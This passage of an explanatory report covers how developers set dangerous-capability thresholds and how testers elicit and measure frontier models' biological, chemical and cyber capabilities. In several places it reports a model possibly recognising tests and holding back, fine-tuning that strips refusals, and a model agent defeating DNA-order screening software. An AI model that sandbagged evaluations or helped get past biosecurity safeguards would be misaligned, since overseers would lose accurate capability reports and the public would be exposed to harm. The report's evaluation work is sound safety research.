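| Anthropic CB-2 | Not specified in the summary of the new wording | Developing new chemical or biological weapons, with the model in place of world-leading specialists |
| Google CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
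| Google Cyber uplift level 1 | Not specified | Additional expected harm on a severe scale from high-impact cyberattacks |

OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at the High level, and during development as well at the Critical level. The definitions in the table date from April 2025, and Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported in August 2026 that the company was revising them. OpenAI was still using the Critical level on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* described it as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws "without a person guiding each step".

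Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns help for non-experts, according to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's assessment of its Claude Mythos Preview model. CB-2 used to cover significant help for attackers such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) revised this threshold to match more closely the threat it had in mind. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the new test is whether the model could functionally replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon, and that Anthropic calls the change a clarification. The new threshold looks harder to reach, because a model that let a team of experts work twice as fast would arguably have met the old one without replacing any of them.

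Google's thresholds, called critical capability levels, are hard to test directly because expected harm depends on how many people would try an attack, which no model test can measure. Google therefore checks models against particular scenarios and sets earlier "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may be approaching a critical level. In April 2026 it added a lower level for weapons that could do significant but not severe harm.

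OpenAI and Google also have thresholds for AI research. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if its effect is equivalent to giving each OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, and the Critical level if it can fully automate AI research. Google has one level for AI that substantially speeds up AI progress and another for AI that can replace any of Google's teams working on AI capabilities at a similar cost. Google also has an exploratory level for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

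### How much developers reveal

Outsiders can't tell from the thresholds alone how developers chose them. Stelling and colleagues, at the research organisation SaferAI, looked for this reasoning in the safety frameworks of twelve companies. They scored each framework from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard) on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked the results.

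The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. On risk modelling, which means working out how a model could lead to harm, Meta scored 41%, xAI 31%, and the other ten between 4% and 29%. xAI had published five steps on the path to a biological or chemical weapon, which Stelling and colleagues considered the best example in any framework. No company gave probabilities or severities for its risk models. None scored above 10% for using red-team findings to update those models, so no company had made a clear public commitment to revise its threat model if it discovered that a supposedly hard step was easy.

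These scores measure what companies published, so a company could score badly despite having excellent private threat models, or score well while doing little about the threats it describes. xAI came second for risk modelling but last for its measures to reduce risk, with 5%. The researchers acknowledge that their scoring involves judgement, and that SaferAI helped G42, an AI company that came third overall, write its framework. They rated a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced.

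Developers have a serious reason to keep parts of their threat models private. A detailed threat model for a biological weapon lists the steps and identifies the one that stops most people, which would help anyone planning an attack. Zhang accepts that secrecy may reduce this danger, but points out that it also prevents outsiders from checking the quality of a test. As a compromise, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI institutes keep a secure register. Researchers would submit their plans before collecting data, independent experts would review the methods, and approved auditors could read the plans later.

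Companies have good reason to keep the technical steps secret, including the hardest one, but much less reason to withhold the attacker's assumed skills and budget, the tools used for comparison, or the amount of risk they would accept. Magic, for example, described its hypothetical attacker without giving real attackers useful information. Yet every company in the SaferAI study scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate, which it could do without revealing any technical steps.

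## How testers bring out a model's capabilities

A weak test can mislead a developer that compares the results with its thresholds. A model may fail a task because it lacks the skill, but it may also fail because it refused, ran out of time or lacked a tool it needed. Testers therefore put a lot of work into elicitation, which means bringing out what the model can do. Before they start, they have to choose which version of the model to test.

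### Three versions of one model

Customers use the production model, with all its safeguards. The developer can give testers a version with the classifiers off but the refusals in place, or a safeguard-free version, which has neither refusals nor classifiers in the domain under test.

| Version | What a test can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Production model | What an ordinary user gets | Whether a failure comes from a classifier, a refusal or a lack of skill |
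| Classifiers off | How much the refusals stop on their own, which matters if an attacker gets past the classifiers | What the model could do if it didn't refuse |
| Safeguard-free | What the model is able to do | What the public can get, or how hard the safeguards are to beat |

The versions should share one checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's parameters, as they did in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Otherwise, a difference in scores could come from later training rather than from the safeguards.

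The version of a model that testers use can greatly change the result. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b a set of long written questions about biological threats. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. A version that OpenAI had retrained to comply and to do better at biology scored higher than the experts, who got about 20%. The choice mattered much less in cybersecurity, where OpenAI's o3 model refused only 0.7% of the hacking tasks, so the team used the production version.

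Training that removes a model's refusals may also make it worse at other things. Testers can check for this with a benchmark of harmless questions. Wallace and colleagues reduced a model's refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly 0% and found that the model could keep its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) combines a model's willingness and ability to answer dangerous questions in one score. It multiplies how often the model answers dangerous questions by its accuracy on harmless questions that stand in for them. If a model answers 10% of the dangerous questions and gets 60% of the harmless ones right, its score is 0.06. If its safeguards are removed and it answers every question, its score rises to 0.6. The gap between the scores with and without safeguards grew with model size in both families the toolkit's developers studied, Llama-3.1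 and Qwen-2.5. They warn that the harmless questions are an imperfect substitute, and a model that knows less about the dangerous questions than about the harmless ones would look more dangerous than it is.

### Experts and prompts

In a long session, a specialist asks the model for help with a realistic problem, checks the answer and follows up on whatever looks wrong or promising. The specialist may notice problems that a fixed list of questions would not reveal, such as an answer that leaves out a crucial condition or a badly worded question that sent the model in the wrong direction.

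These sessions take a lot of time. The blog post *Red-teaming* puts the return at roughly one unit of impact per unit of effort, so testers have to choose between studying one scenario closely and covering many thinly. A team that spends its whole exercise on one kind of cyberattack won't learn whether the model would help with phishing. The findings also depend on who runs the tests. There are no common standards yet, so two teams can test the same model with different access and timescales and produce results that can't be compared.

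Testers can use what specialists learn to write better prompts, which are easy to reuse. A prompt can set out the goal, the steps and the form of the answer, and it can include worked examples (similar problems with their solutions). Such prompts help most when the model has the knowledge but misinterprets the task. Worked examples are especially useful with a model that has only had its first stage of training, because they give it a pattern to continue.

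A prompt can't make up for knowledge the model lacks unless the tester includes that knowledge in it. In OpenAI's study, every model scored 0% on the simulated computer networks until the testers added hints. A score with hints shows what the model could do for someone who already knew the hints, so testers should report it separately. If testers write 50 prompts and keep the one with the highest score, part of its score is luck, so they should also try that prompt on new questions.

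### Tools and scaffolds

Scaffolds take more engineering than prompts. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, measured how far a scaffold alone can move the score of an unchanged model. GAIA is a benchmark of general research tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace ran five models on 139 of its questions, with three attempts at each, under these scaffolds:

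- ReAct, a standard design, lets the model alternate between reasoning and using tools.
- Planner-Actor-Rater has the model play three roles. It divides up the task, carries out the parts and reviews the progress.
- Planner-then-executor makes the model write a plan without any tools, then gives the plan to a fresh session that carries it out.

On the harder questions, the gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 6 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 14 for Claude Opus 4.7, 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 20 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The results did not support Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold.

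The Opus figure is probably too low. A software fault stopped many of its runs with the two more structured scaffolds, and Starace counted these as wrong answers. Without the affected runs, the gap doubled to 28 points. That figure may also be unreliable, because the runs that crashed may have been on harder questions than the rest. ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, which may explain some of the gap. Even a 14-point gap could decide whether a model appears to be above or below a threshold.

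No scaffold was best for every model. Planner-Actor-Rater beat ReAct on the harder questions for Anthropic's models but not for Google's or OpenAI's. Using one scaffold for every model is fair in one sense, but it may badly underestimate some of them. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a more extreme case. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a neutral scaffold and 99.9% with a specialised one that rival developers couldn't use.

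### More computation per answer

Many models reason in writing before they answer, and they often do better if testers let them write more. Testers measure the amount in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a document on its August updates to GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it tests safety at the lowest reasoning setting in use, because that covers most conversations, and tests capabilities at the highest setting, "to get an upper bound". The highest setting is right for a capability test, but the result is an upper bound only for that set-up.

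In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models work on each task for far longer than usual. The team, most of it at UK AISI, ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks. Whenever a conversation became too long, the software replaced the older part with a summary written by the model. The model could submit up to 999 answers, and after each one it was prompted to improve the answer or try something quite different. In half of the runs, the model also received feedback on how well each answer had done.

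| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench, command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
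| HealthBench, medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The small gain on SWE-Bench Pro is unsurprising because the token limit less than doubled. On HealthBench, the models barely improved with 625 times the usual limit, which is much better evidence that extra tokens don't help with that kind of task. The FrontierMath result is less certain than it looks, because the team used only 12 problems and the spread around the average gain was about 11 points.

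Small token limits also hide progress between models. As the limit rose on FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving fairly early, while the newer ones generally kept gaining. If testers give each generation the same small number of tokens, they may conclude that a new model is hardly better than the last when it makes much better use of a higher limit.

The team counted a run as solved if any of its answers was right, even when the model never learned which one. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25.2 points if the model learned whether it was right and 9.3 if it did not. The headline scores are therefore higher than what an attacker who can't recognise a correct answer would get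 from the model.

Extra computation does not always help. Wallace and colleagues had several copies of gpt-oss answer multiple-choice biology questions independently and took the most common answer. This did not improve the scores, probably because the copies tended to make the same mistakes.

### Repeated attempts

Testers can also start the model afresh and let it try the whole task again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

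1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt at a task independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. A tester who tried once would almost certainly see a failure, but an attacker who tried 20 times would probably succeed. After 59 attempts, the chance of at least one success exceeds 95%.

The formula assumes that p is the same each time, so testers can get a wrong estimate if they use an average over many tasks. Suppose a model has a 10% chance per attempt of solving each of half the tasks and no chance of solving the rest. Its average success rate is 5%, but 20 attempts at each task would solve only about 44% of them, and more attempts could never raise that above 50%. Testers should therefore measure the success rate of repeated attempts directly where practical.

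Wallace and colleagues did this for capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a prepared program or system and find a hidden piece of text. They fitted a curve to their results and extended it to get a rough estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones.

Whether an attacker can make 367 attempts depends on the attack. Someone looking for flaws in open-source software can download a copy, run the model against it in private and see at once whether an attack works. Failures cost only computing time. On a live network, each failure may alert the defenders. If an attempt has a 5% chance of success and each failure has a 10% chance of getting the attacker locked out, the chance of ever succeeding is

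0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 34%,

however patient the attacker is. Repeated attempts are also much less useful in a laboratory, where each one can take weeks and use up materials. A person who can't tell a sound set of instructions from a flawed one gains little by asking the model for 20 versions.

### Further training

Training the model on the task takes the most work. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it this way, so before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. They assumed the attacker had expertise in machine learning, relevant data and perhaps millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but lacked the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

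The team trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. It used the same software that OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. One round of training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. For biology, the team also trained it to use a web browser and to answer specialist questions, including some that involved finding mistakes in laboratory instructions. For cybersecurity, the team trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and kept professional-level challenges back for the final test.

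Biology scores rose substantially on many tests. Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from the browser. The trained model was one point better than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and worse on the others. On SecureBio's tests it did about as well as o3 on average, and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model, with browsing. It still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions.

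Training improved the model's performance on cybersecurity tasks very little. Its score on professional challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and it still solved none of the simulated networks without hints. The model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser didn't help much either. The model didn't try to use it 74% of the time, and what it found there helped only 4% of the time. The team also trained the model to imitate successful runs by a stronger model and had it choose the best of several possible next steps. None of these extra methods added more than four points.

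OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the trained model did not reach the High level in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The results contributed to the decision to release the weights.

Wallace and colleagues list reasons why a determined attacker might do better than they did. Their training data was fairly small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws, and their scaffolds were simple. They also didn't restore the biological material that OpenAI had removed or reduced in the model's original training. An attacker might gain little by restoring it, though, because OpenAI had not made the same reductions for its o4-mini model, and o4-mini did about as well in biology.

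The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates how much risk gpt-oss adds, because OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training but tested the other models as they were. An attacker could have improved those too. Even so, the researchers caution against judging a release only by how much risk it adds beyond existing models.

### Refusals and faults that look like inability

A model can score low because it refuses questions it could have answered. Suppose it gets 45 of 100 questions right and 15 wrong, and refuses the other 40. If the tester counts refusals as failures, it scores 45%. If the tester leaves them out, as SecureBio does in its knowledge tests, it scores 75%. Counting every refusal as a correct answer gives 85%, the most the model could have scored. The 75% figure is a fair estimate only if the refused questions were about as hard as the others. Testing a version of the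 model without safeguards avoids having to guess how it would have done on those questions.

Software faults cause the same kind of error. In Starace's study, about a fifth of Claude Opus 4.7's attempts at the harder questions with the two structured scaffolds failed to finish, mostly because the provider's software mishandled the data. Other runs stopped because a document had too many pages or a conversation grew too long. McFadyen and colleagues reran every attempt in which a single response had hit the time limit.

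Some cases are harder to classify. Wallace and colleagues saw gpt-oss wait on slow commands until its time ran out, make mistakes with its tools and give up on promising approaches too soon. These were real weaknesses that training did not remove, but better software might have worked around some of them, for instance by warning the model about the time limit. Testers have to read the records of failed attempts to find such cases, because a table of scores doesn't show them.

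A model may also recognise that it is being tested and hold back. OpenAI reports more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

### What success and failure prove

A model that completes a task in a fair test can do that task, but a failure shows only that it failed with the testers' prompts, tools, token limit and number of attempts. Starace points out that METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, therefore treats its published figures as reasonable lower bounds. A lower bound can be far below a model's actual ability. In an earlier comparison that Starace cites, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on a set of programming problems with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

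A success is convincing evidence of capability only if the model didn't cheat. Capture-the-flag solutions are often online, so Wallace and colleagues blocked websites that contained them, along with pages that mentioned the hidden text the model had to find. A single success may also be luck. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model succeeded in at least two separate runs. That rule is sensible for comparing models but too strict for judging the threat from an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

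A model may be able to do a task even if it fails many times in a row. If it fails all 60 attempts in a test, its true success rate could still be as high as 4.9%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who tried 20 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers would need about 1,200 failures in a row to show, with the same confidence, that the attacker's chance is no more than about 5%.

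### Arguing for an upper limit

To judge whether a model is below a capability threshold when testers fail to bring out the capability, developers can give the testers more advantages than an attacker would have. If skilled people with a safeguard-free model, good tools and a large budget can't get it to do something, someone with fewer of these advantages probably can't either. The argument is stronger when the testers have tried several different methods and none of them helped.

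OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with o3, which it had already judged to be below the High level. The specially trained gpt-oss generally did no better than o3, so OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was below High too. This conclusion depends on OpenAI having been right about o3 and on the tests measuring the skills that matter. In biology there may not have been much room for error, because OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a product more recent than o3, as High. OpenAI was also judging a model it wanted to release.

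Testers can look at whether the score is still rising as well. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much each model gained from the last doubling of its token limit and converted this to a rate per tenfold increase:

(score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log10(2).

A model whose score rose from 60% to 61% in the last doubling of tokens would be gaining 3.3 points per tenfold increase. The researchers treated a gain of less than one point per tenfold increase as nearly flat. All ten models they examined on capture-the-flag challenges were still improving faster than that at 50 million tokens, so those scores can't serve as upper limits. A flat curve would be more reassuring, but it would apply only to the scaffold tested, because a different one might start the score rising again.

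Testers can also set a task that is easier than the real attack. Wallace and colleagues expected a security professional to solve all of their simulated networks, which were simpler than a real company's. The failure of gpt-oss was good evidence that it lacked skills an attacker would need, though success would not have proved it dangerous. This approach works only while models fail the easier tasks. Zhang recounts that in February 2026, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. The company warned that ruling out its next threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible".

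David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons that month that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but can't show that it is safe. This is logically correct, but some failures to bring out a dangerous capability are still more informative than others. OpenAI's failure to teach gpt-oss to break into simple networks is more informative than a model's failure to answer a single question, because the company tried hard and had the means to succeed.

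### Do the tests exceed any real attacker's means?

One objection to this effort is that it makes models look more dangerous than they are. Few criminals have millions of dollars for computing or OpenAI's training software. Only a small group has access to a hosted model without its safeguards, and nobody tells an attacker whether the model's answer about a weapon is correct.

Test conditions can be more generous than those a real attacker would face, so a test score isn't a reliable forecast of what criminals will do. If a model fails even under generous conditions, the failure is more reassuring. If it succeeds, the testers have found a capability but haven't shown that the attacker in their threat model could use it. They then need a second test, with that attacker's budget, skills and number of attempts.

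McFadyen and colleagues suggest reporting scores across a wide range of token limits instead of at one. A developer could then see whether a dangerous capability appears with $10 worth of tokens, which someone with little money could buy, or only with $100,000 worth, which would take a well-funded group.

Some generous conditions are also more realistic than they seem. A hacker can see whether a program succeeds in breaking in, which is the same feedback a tester's scoring software would give. A successful jailbreak can give an outsider much of what a model without safeguards offers, which is why Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without safeguards to estimate what attackers could get from the public version. And a budget that only a large company can afford today may be affordable for a small group in a few years.

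## Testing for biological and chemical misuse

Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs knowledge, materials, equipment and practical skill. A language model can supply much of the knowledge, but it can't do the laboratory work. Testers therefore want to know both what a model can do on a computer and whether its help makes a difference to someone working in a laboratory.

Testers can assess a model's potential for biological and chemical misuse by giving it difficult questions, setting research tasks for an agent, having experts judge the model's help, or running a trial in which some people work with a model and others without one. A question set takes hours to run, while a laboratory trial takes months and needs many volunteers. This is probably why system cards contain many benchmark scores and researchers have published only one randomised trial of novices doing real laboratory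 work.

### Questions about laboratory work

Götting and colleagues introduced the *Virology Capabilities Test* (VCT) in 2025. Its 322 questions, many with images, cover practical problems in virology and focus on know-how that people usually pick up by doing the work. Each question lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it marks every true statement and no false one. A random guess on a question with five statements has a 1 in 32 chance of being correct.

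SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, puts the expert baseline at 21.6% for virologists answering questions in their own specialities with internet access. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in the original study. The experts' scores are low partly because someone who judges four statements out of five correctly gets no marks. A model that scores 60% knows a lot about laboratory work that the experts couldn't supply when asked, but this marking means it is not three times as good a virologist as they are.

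The questions are also easier than real laboratory work in one respect, because the question writer has already noticed that something went wrong and picked out the details that matter. A novice with a failed experiment has to do both before asking the model anything.

Refusals can distort scores on these tests, and OpenAI has published figures on the size of this effect. In October 2026 it released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same parameters as GPT-6 Astra and differs only in what it will answer and who can use it. OpenAI tested both models on biological risk questions it had developed with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy.

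| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Rosalind-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 29.2% | 9.4% |
| Correct, with refusals not counted as correct | 63.3% | 78.3% |
| Correct as a share of questions answered (rough calculation) | 89% | 86% |

The two models have identical parameters, so they should score the same, and they do once the refused questions are left out. With those questions included, the biology model scores 15 points higher. The last row is approximate because OpenAI scored the most common of 32 answers to each question and may have counted refusals differently.

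When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85.0%, above the 80% that the company treats as indicating its High level. With that adjustment, the model passed the High mark on three of four biological tests. OpenAI cautions that the tests measure particular abilities and don't fully assess whether a model could cause biological harm.

### Research tasks for agents

Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) point out that agents can now do computer-based biology that used to require experienced biologists. Their benchmark, *ABC-Bench*, tests agents on tasks of this kind that matter for biosecurity. An agent has to plan the work, write code, run specialised software and deal with errors, so a good score is better evidence of practical ability than a correct answer to a question.

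Biologists already have AI tools for designing molecules, but these can be hard for outsiders to use. An agent that could choose and run the right tool might remove that obstacle. RAND, a research organisation, tested whether seven agents could pick suitable tools for a given task, then studied closely how the agents used two of the tools. RAND considers such assessments limited so far, and its own covers only the early stages of using these tools.

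Agent tasks have given less clear results than question sets. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model beat every human expert score on the knowledge tests. It also did well on the agent tasks, but SecureBio found those results less conclusive. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best results of any model on every part of a protein-design task that it attempted, but it refused to do the highest-level planning. A single score for the whole task would therefore mix capability with refusal.

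All of this work is done on computers. Software can check whether a design has the right features, but only laboratory experiments can show whether it works.

### Expert judgement

Experts can assess answers to questions that have no marking key. Google once had specialists judge whether two versions of Gemini could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Experts can also follow up on an answer, as they did in Anthropic's 2023 project.

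Vaccaro and colleagues object that such experts usually rate the model's answers without trying to use them. A novice may be unable to follow an answer rated "accurate and detailed", and experts may misjudge this because they fill small gaps without noticing. Vaccaro and colleagues also cite a report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an organisation that works on weapons risks, in which specialists differed widely on how much AI threatens biosecurity and what to do about it. The conclusion of a panel of two or three experts may therefore depend on who was invited.

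### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio used question sets, agent tasks, refusal tests and its own virologists in one assessment of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. It received the model on 26 October 2026 and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

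The testers had a version without safeguards, a version with only the biological classifiers off, and three set-ups with full production safeguards. Partway through, OpenAI replaced the version with the biological classifiers off, and its reasons for doing so were the most important finding.

| Test | What the model has to do | Result for GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| VCT and VCT-v2 | Answer questions about practical virology; the second version is harder to solve by shortcuts | About 61% on both, roughly 3 points above GPT-6 Astra |
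| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Answer questions about human pathogens | Modestly higher than before |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Answer questions about molecular biology | Lower than before |
| World-Class Biology | Answer highly specialised biology questions | Lower than before |
| ReproBAIT | Rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific paper | 77.9% to 106.6%, depending on the task (safeguard-free) |
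| Advanced Screening Evasion | Get past software that screens orders for DNA | 69.8%, against 72.8% for GPT-6 Astra (both safeguard-free) |

SecureBio concluded that the model was still highly capable but not a distinct step up from its predecessors. The table supports this, since the three-point gain on VCT is small and details of the test set-up can move scores by nearly as much. For example, on 30 October OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's score on World-Class Biology from 61.6% to 59.2%, because that model could search the web during the test and the models it was compared with could not. OpenAI also has no special lead on VCT, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is near the top of SecureBio's chart too.

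The scores themselves are more worrying than the change in them. GPT-6.2 Astra scored nearly three times the expert baseline on VCT, and rebuilding a published research tool well enough to match or beat the original takes skill. The same skill is useful for legitimate biology, so a developer can't simply remove it through training.

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether customers are asking for something dangerous, and the screening task measures whether an agent could defeat that kind of software. A company may also check who the customer is, so a score of 69.8% doesn't mean that about 70% of real orders would get through. A customer whose order did get through would still have to do the laboratory work. Even so, the result gives those companies a good reason not to rely on software alone.

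SecureBio's knowledge scores leave out refused questions, so it looked at refusals separately. On the screening task, the first version without classifiers refused 2.1% of requests, while earlier models tested the same way had refused all of them. In some cases the new model replaced the dangerous input with a harmless one and kept helping. That reduces the immediate risk, but SecureBio warned that a user might be able to apply the same help to a harmful input.

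After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request on the task with the classifiers off. In the versions with production safeguards, the classifiers had blocked every request. Someone who tested only the public set-up would therefore have recorded 100% refusals before and after the fix and missed the fault.

The fault matters whenever an attacker gets past the classifiers or OpenAI turns them off for a trusted customer. OpenAI fixed it in about a week, which supports testing before release. But OpenAI knew which task the model had failed, so perfect refusal on that task is weak evidence that the model would refuse other dangerous requests. SecureBio also used BioTIER, a benchmark that checks whether a model refuses hazardous biology questions and answers harmless ones. A broad test like this is better for finding out whether a fix has left the model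 too cautious or not cautious enough on other requests.

### OpenAI's new biology tests

In its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol High for biological and chemical risk, one level below Critical. Mowshowitz reads the card's results as a slight decline on the tests for the High level and a little progress on those for Critical. The card also describes several new tests, which Turner quotes at length in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Most are meant to measure scientific judgement and originality, which matter more for inventing a new threat than for copying a known one.

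In Bio-Probe, the model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment will support the hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 results from seven academics who had not yet shared them publicly, so the model can't have seen the outcomes in its training data. This avoids a common problem with benchmarks, but the sample is very small. If a model predicted 14 of the 21 results correctly, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 43% to 85%, a range that includes the 50% expected from random guessing. OpenAI describes the test as exploratory.

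EUREKA-Bench tests whether a model can invent methods for predicting properties such as a protein's stability or an enzyme's function. One score measures the method's accuracy on data the model hasn't seen, and another measures its novelty. OpenAI reasons that open-ended creativity could lead to threats nobody has thought of. Scoring novelty separately is sensible, because a new method that works is more worrying than a strange one that fails or a standard one that works. However, inventing prediction methods is very different from developing weapons, and OpenAI has not shown that skill at the first predicts skill at the second.

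Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, used a simulation to test how much of a laboratory project the model could carry out alone. The project involved genetically modifying three harmless organisms and would have taken weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to design the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, with no further guidance after it started. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-funded facility, so the result is more relevant to a large organisation than to a novice with few resources. The result also depends on how faithfully the simulation reproduces the ways real experiments fail.

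The Sequitur test showed large improvements, according to Mowshowitz, while OpenAI's own tests suggested little change. These results don't necessarily conflict. A model could get much better at managing a long project without learning more biology, and question sets would barely measure the difference. Mowshowitz instead suspects that the model held back in some of the tests, though he offers this only as the explanation that fits best. OpenAI has not yet decided what Sequitur result would count as worrying, so the test can't trigger a decision, although it can inform one.

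OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to look for new threats using a version of the model without safeguards. They were to use short, open-ended prompts, as someone without specialised knowledge might when searching for dangerous ideas. They worked in a secure environment and shared no details outside the testing group. They concluded that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation".

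This is reassuring about an attacker who knows little and hopes the model will supply the idea, but less so about a specialist who already has a partial idea and argues with the model for a month, because the experts were instructed not to work that way. Outsiders also can't check the verdict, and it is hard to see how they could, since publishing the model's best ideas would itself be dangerous. OpenAI has begun to prepare for a model that reaches Critical in biology, and is developing four scenarios for its threat models.

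### From written plans to the laboratory

Early trials with human participants tested planning. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had teams plan an imaginary attack with or without a language model, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. In the same month, OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), a trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of answers on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. These studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models were far weaker than today's, the groups were small, and neither study tested practical work.

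*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) describes a trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with either mid-2025 language models and the internet or the internet only. The participants attempted a series of harmless tasks that together resembled a more worrying laboratory workflow.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the workflow (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The models made no detectable difference to this main result, but with only nine successes in total, the trial could not measure a small or moderate difference. By a standard approximation, the true completion rate with models could be anywhere from about a fifth of the rate without them to 2.8 times that rate.

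A trial with groups of this size would very probably detect a fivefold increase, the effect that Vaccaro and colleagues suggest planning for. To detect a doubling from 6.6% with the same reliability, researchers would need about 525 people in each group. The trial is therefore good evidence that models of mid-2025 did not transform what novices could do in a laboratory, but it does not show that the models gave no help.

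The group with language models had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, including one where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without them. None of the differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that people with language models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so access to the models could have moderately reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. They did this analysis after seeing the main result, which is another reason for caution.

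If help raised the chance of completing each of three independent tasks by a factor of only 1.4, the chance of completing all three would rise about 2.7 times (1.4³). The completion figures can't rule out an increase that large.

A second study from February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect. Researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and the University of California, Berkeley, had novices work through eight sets of biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for some problems. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet.

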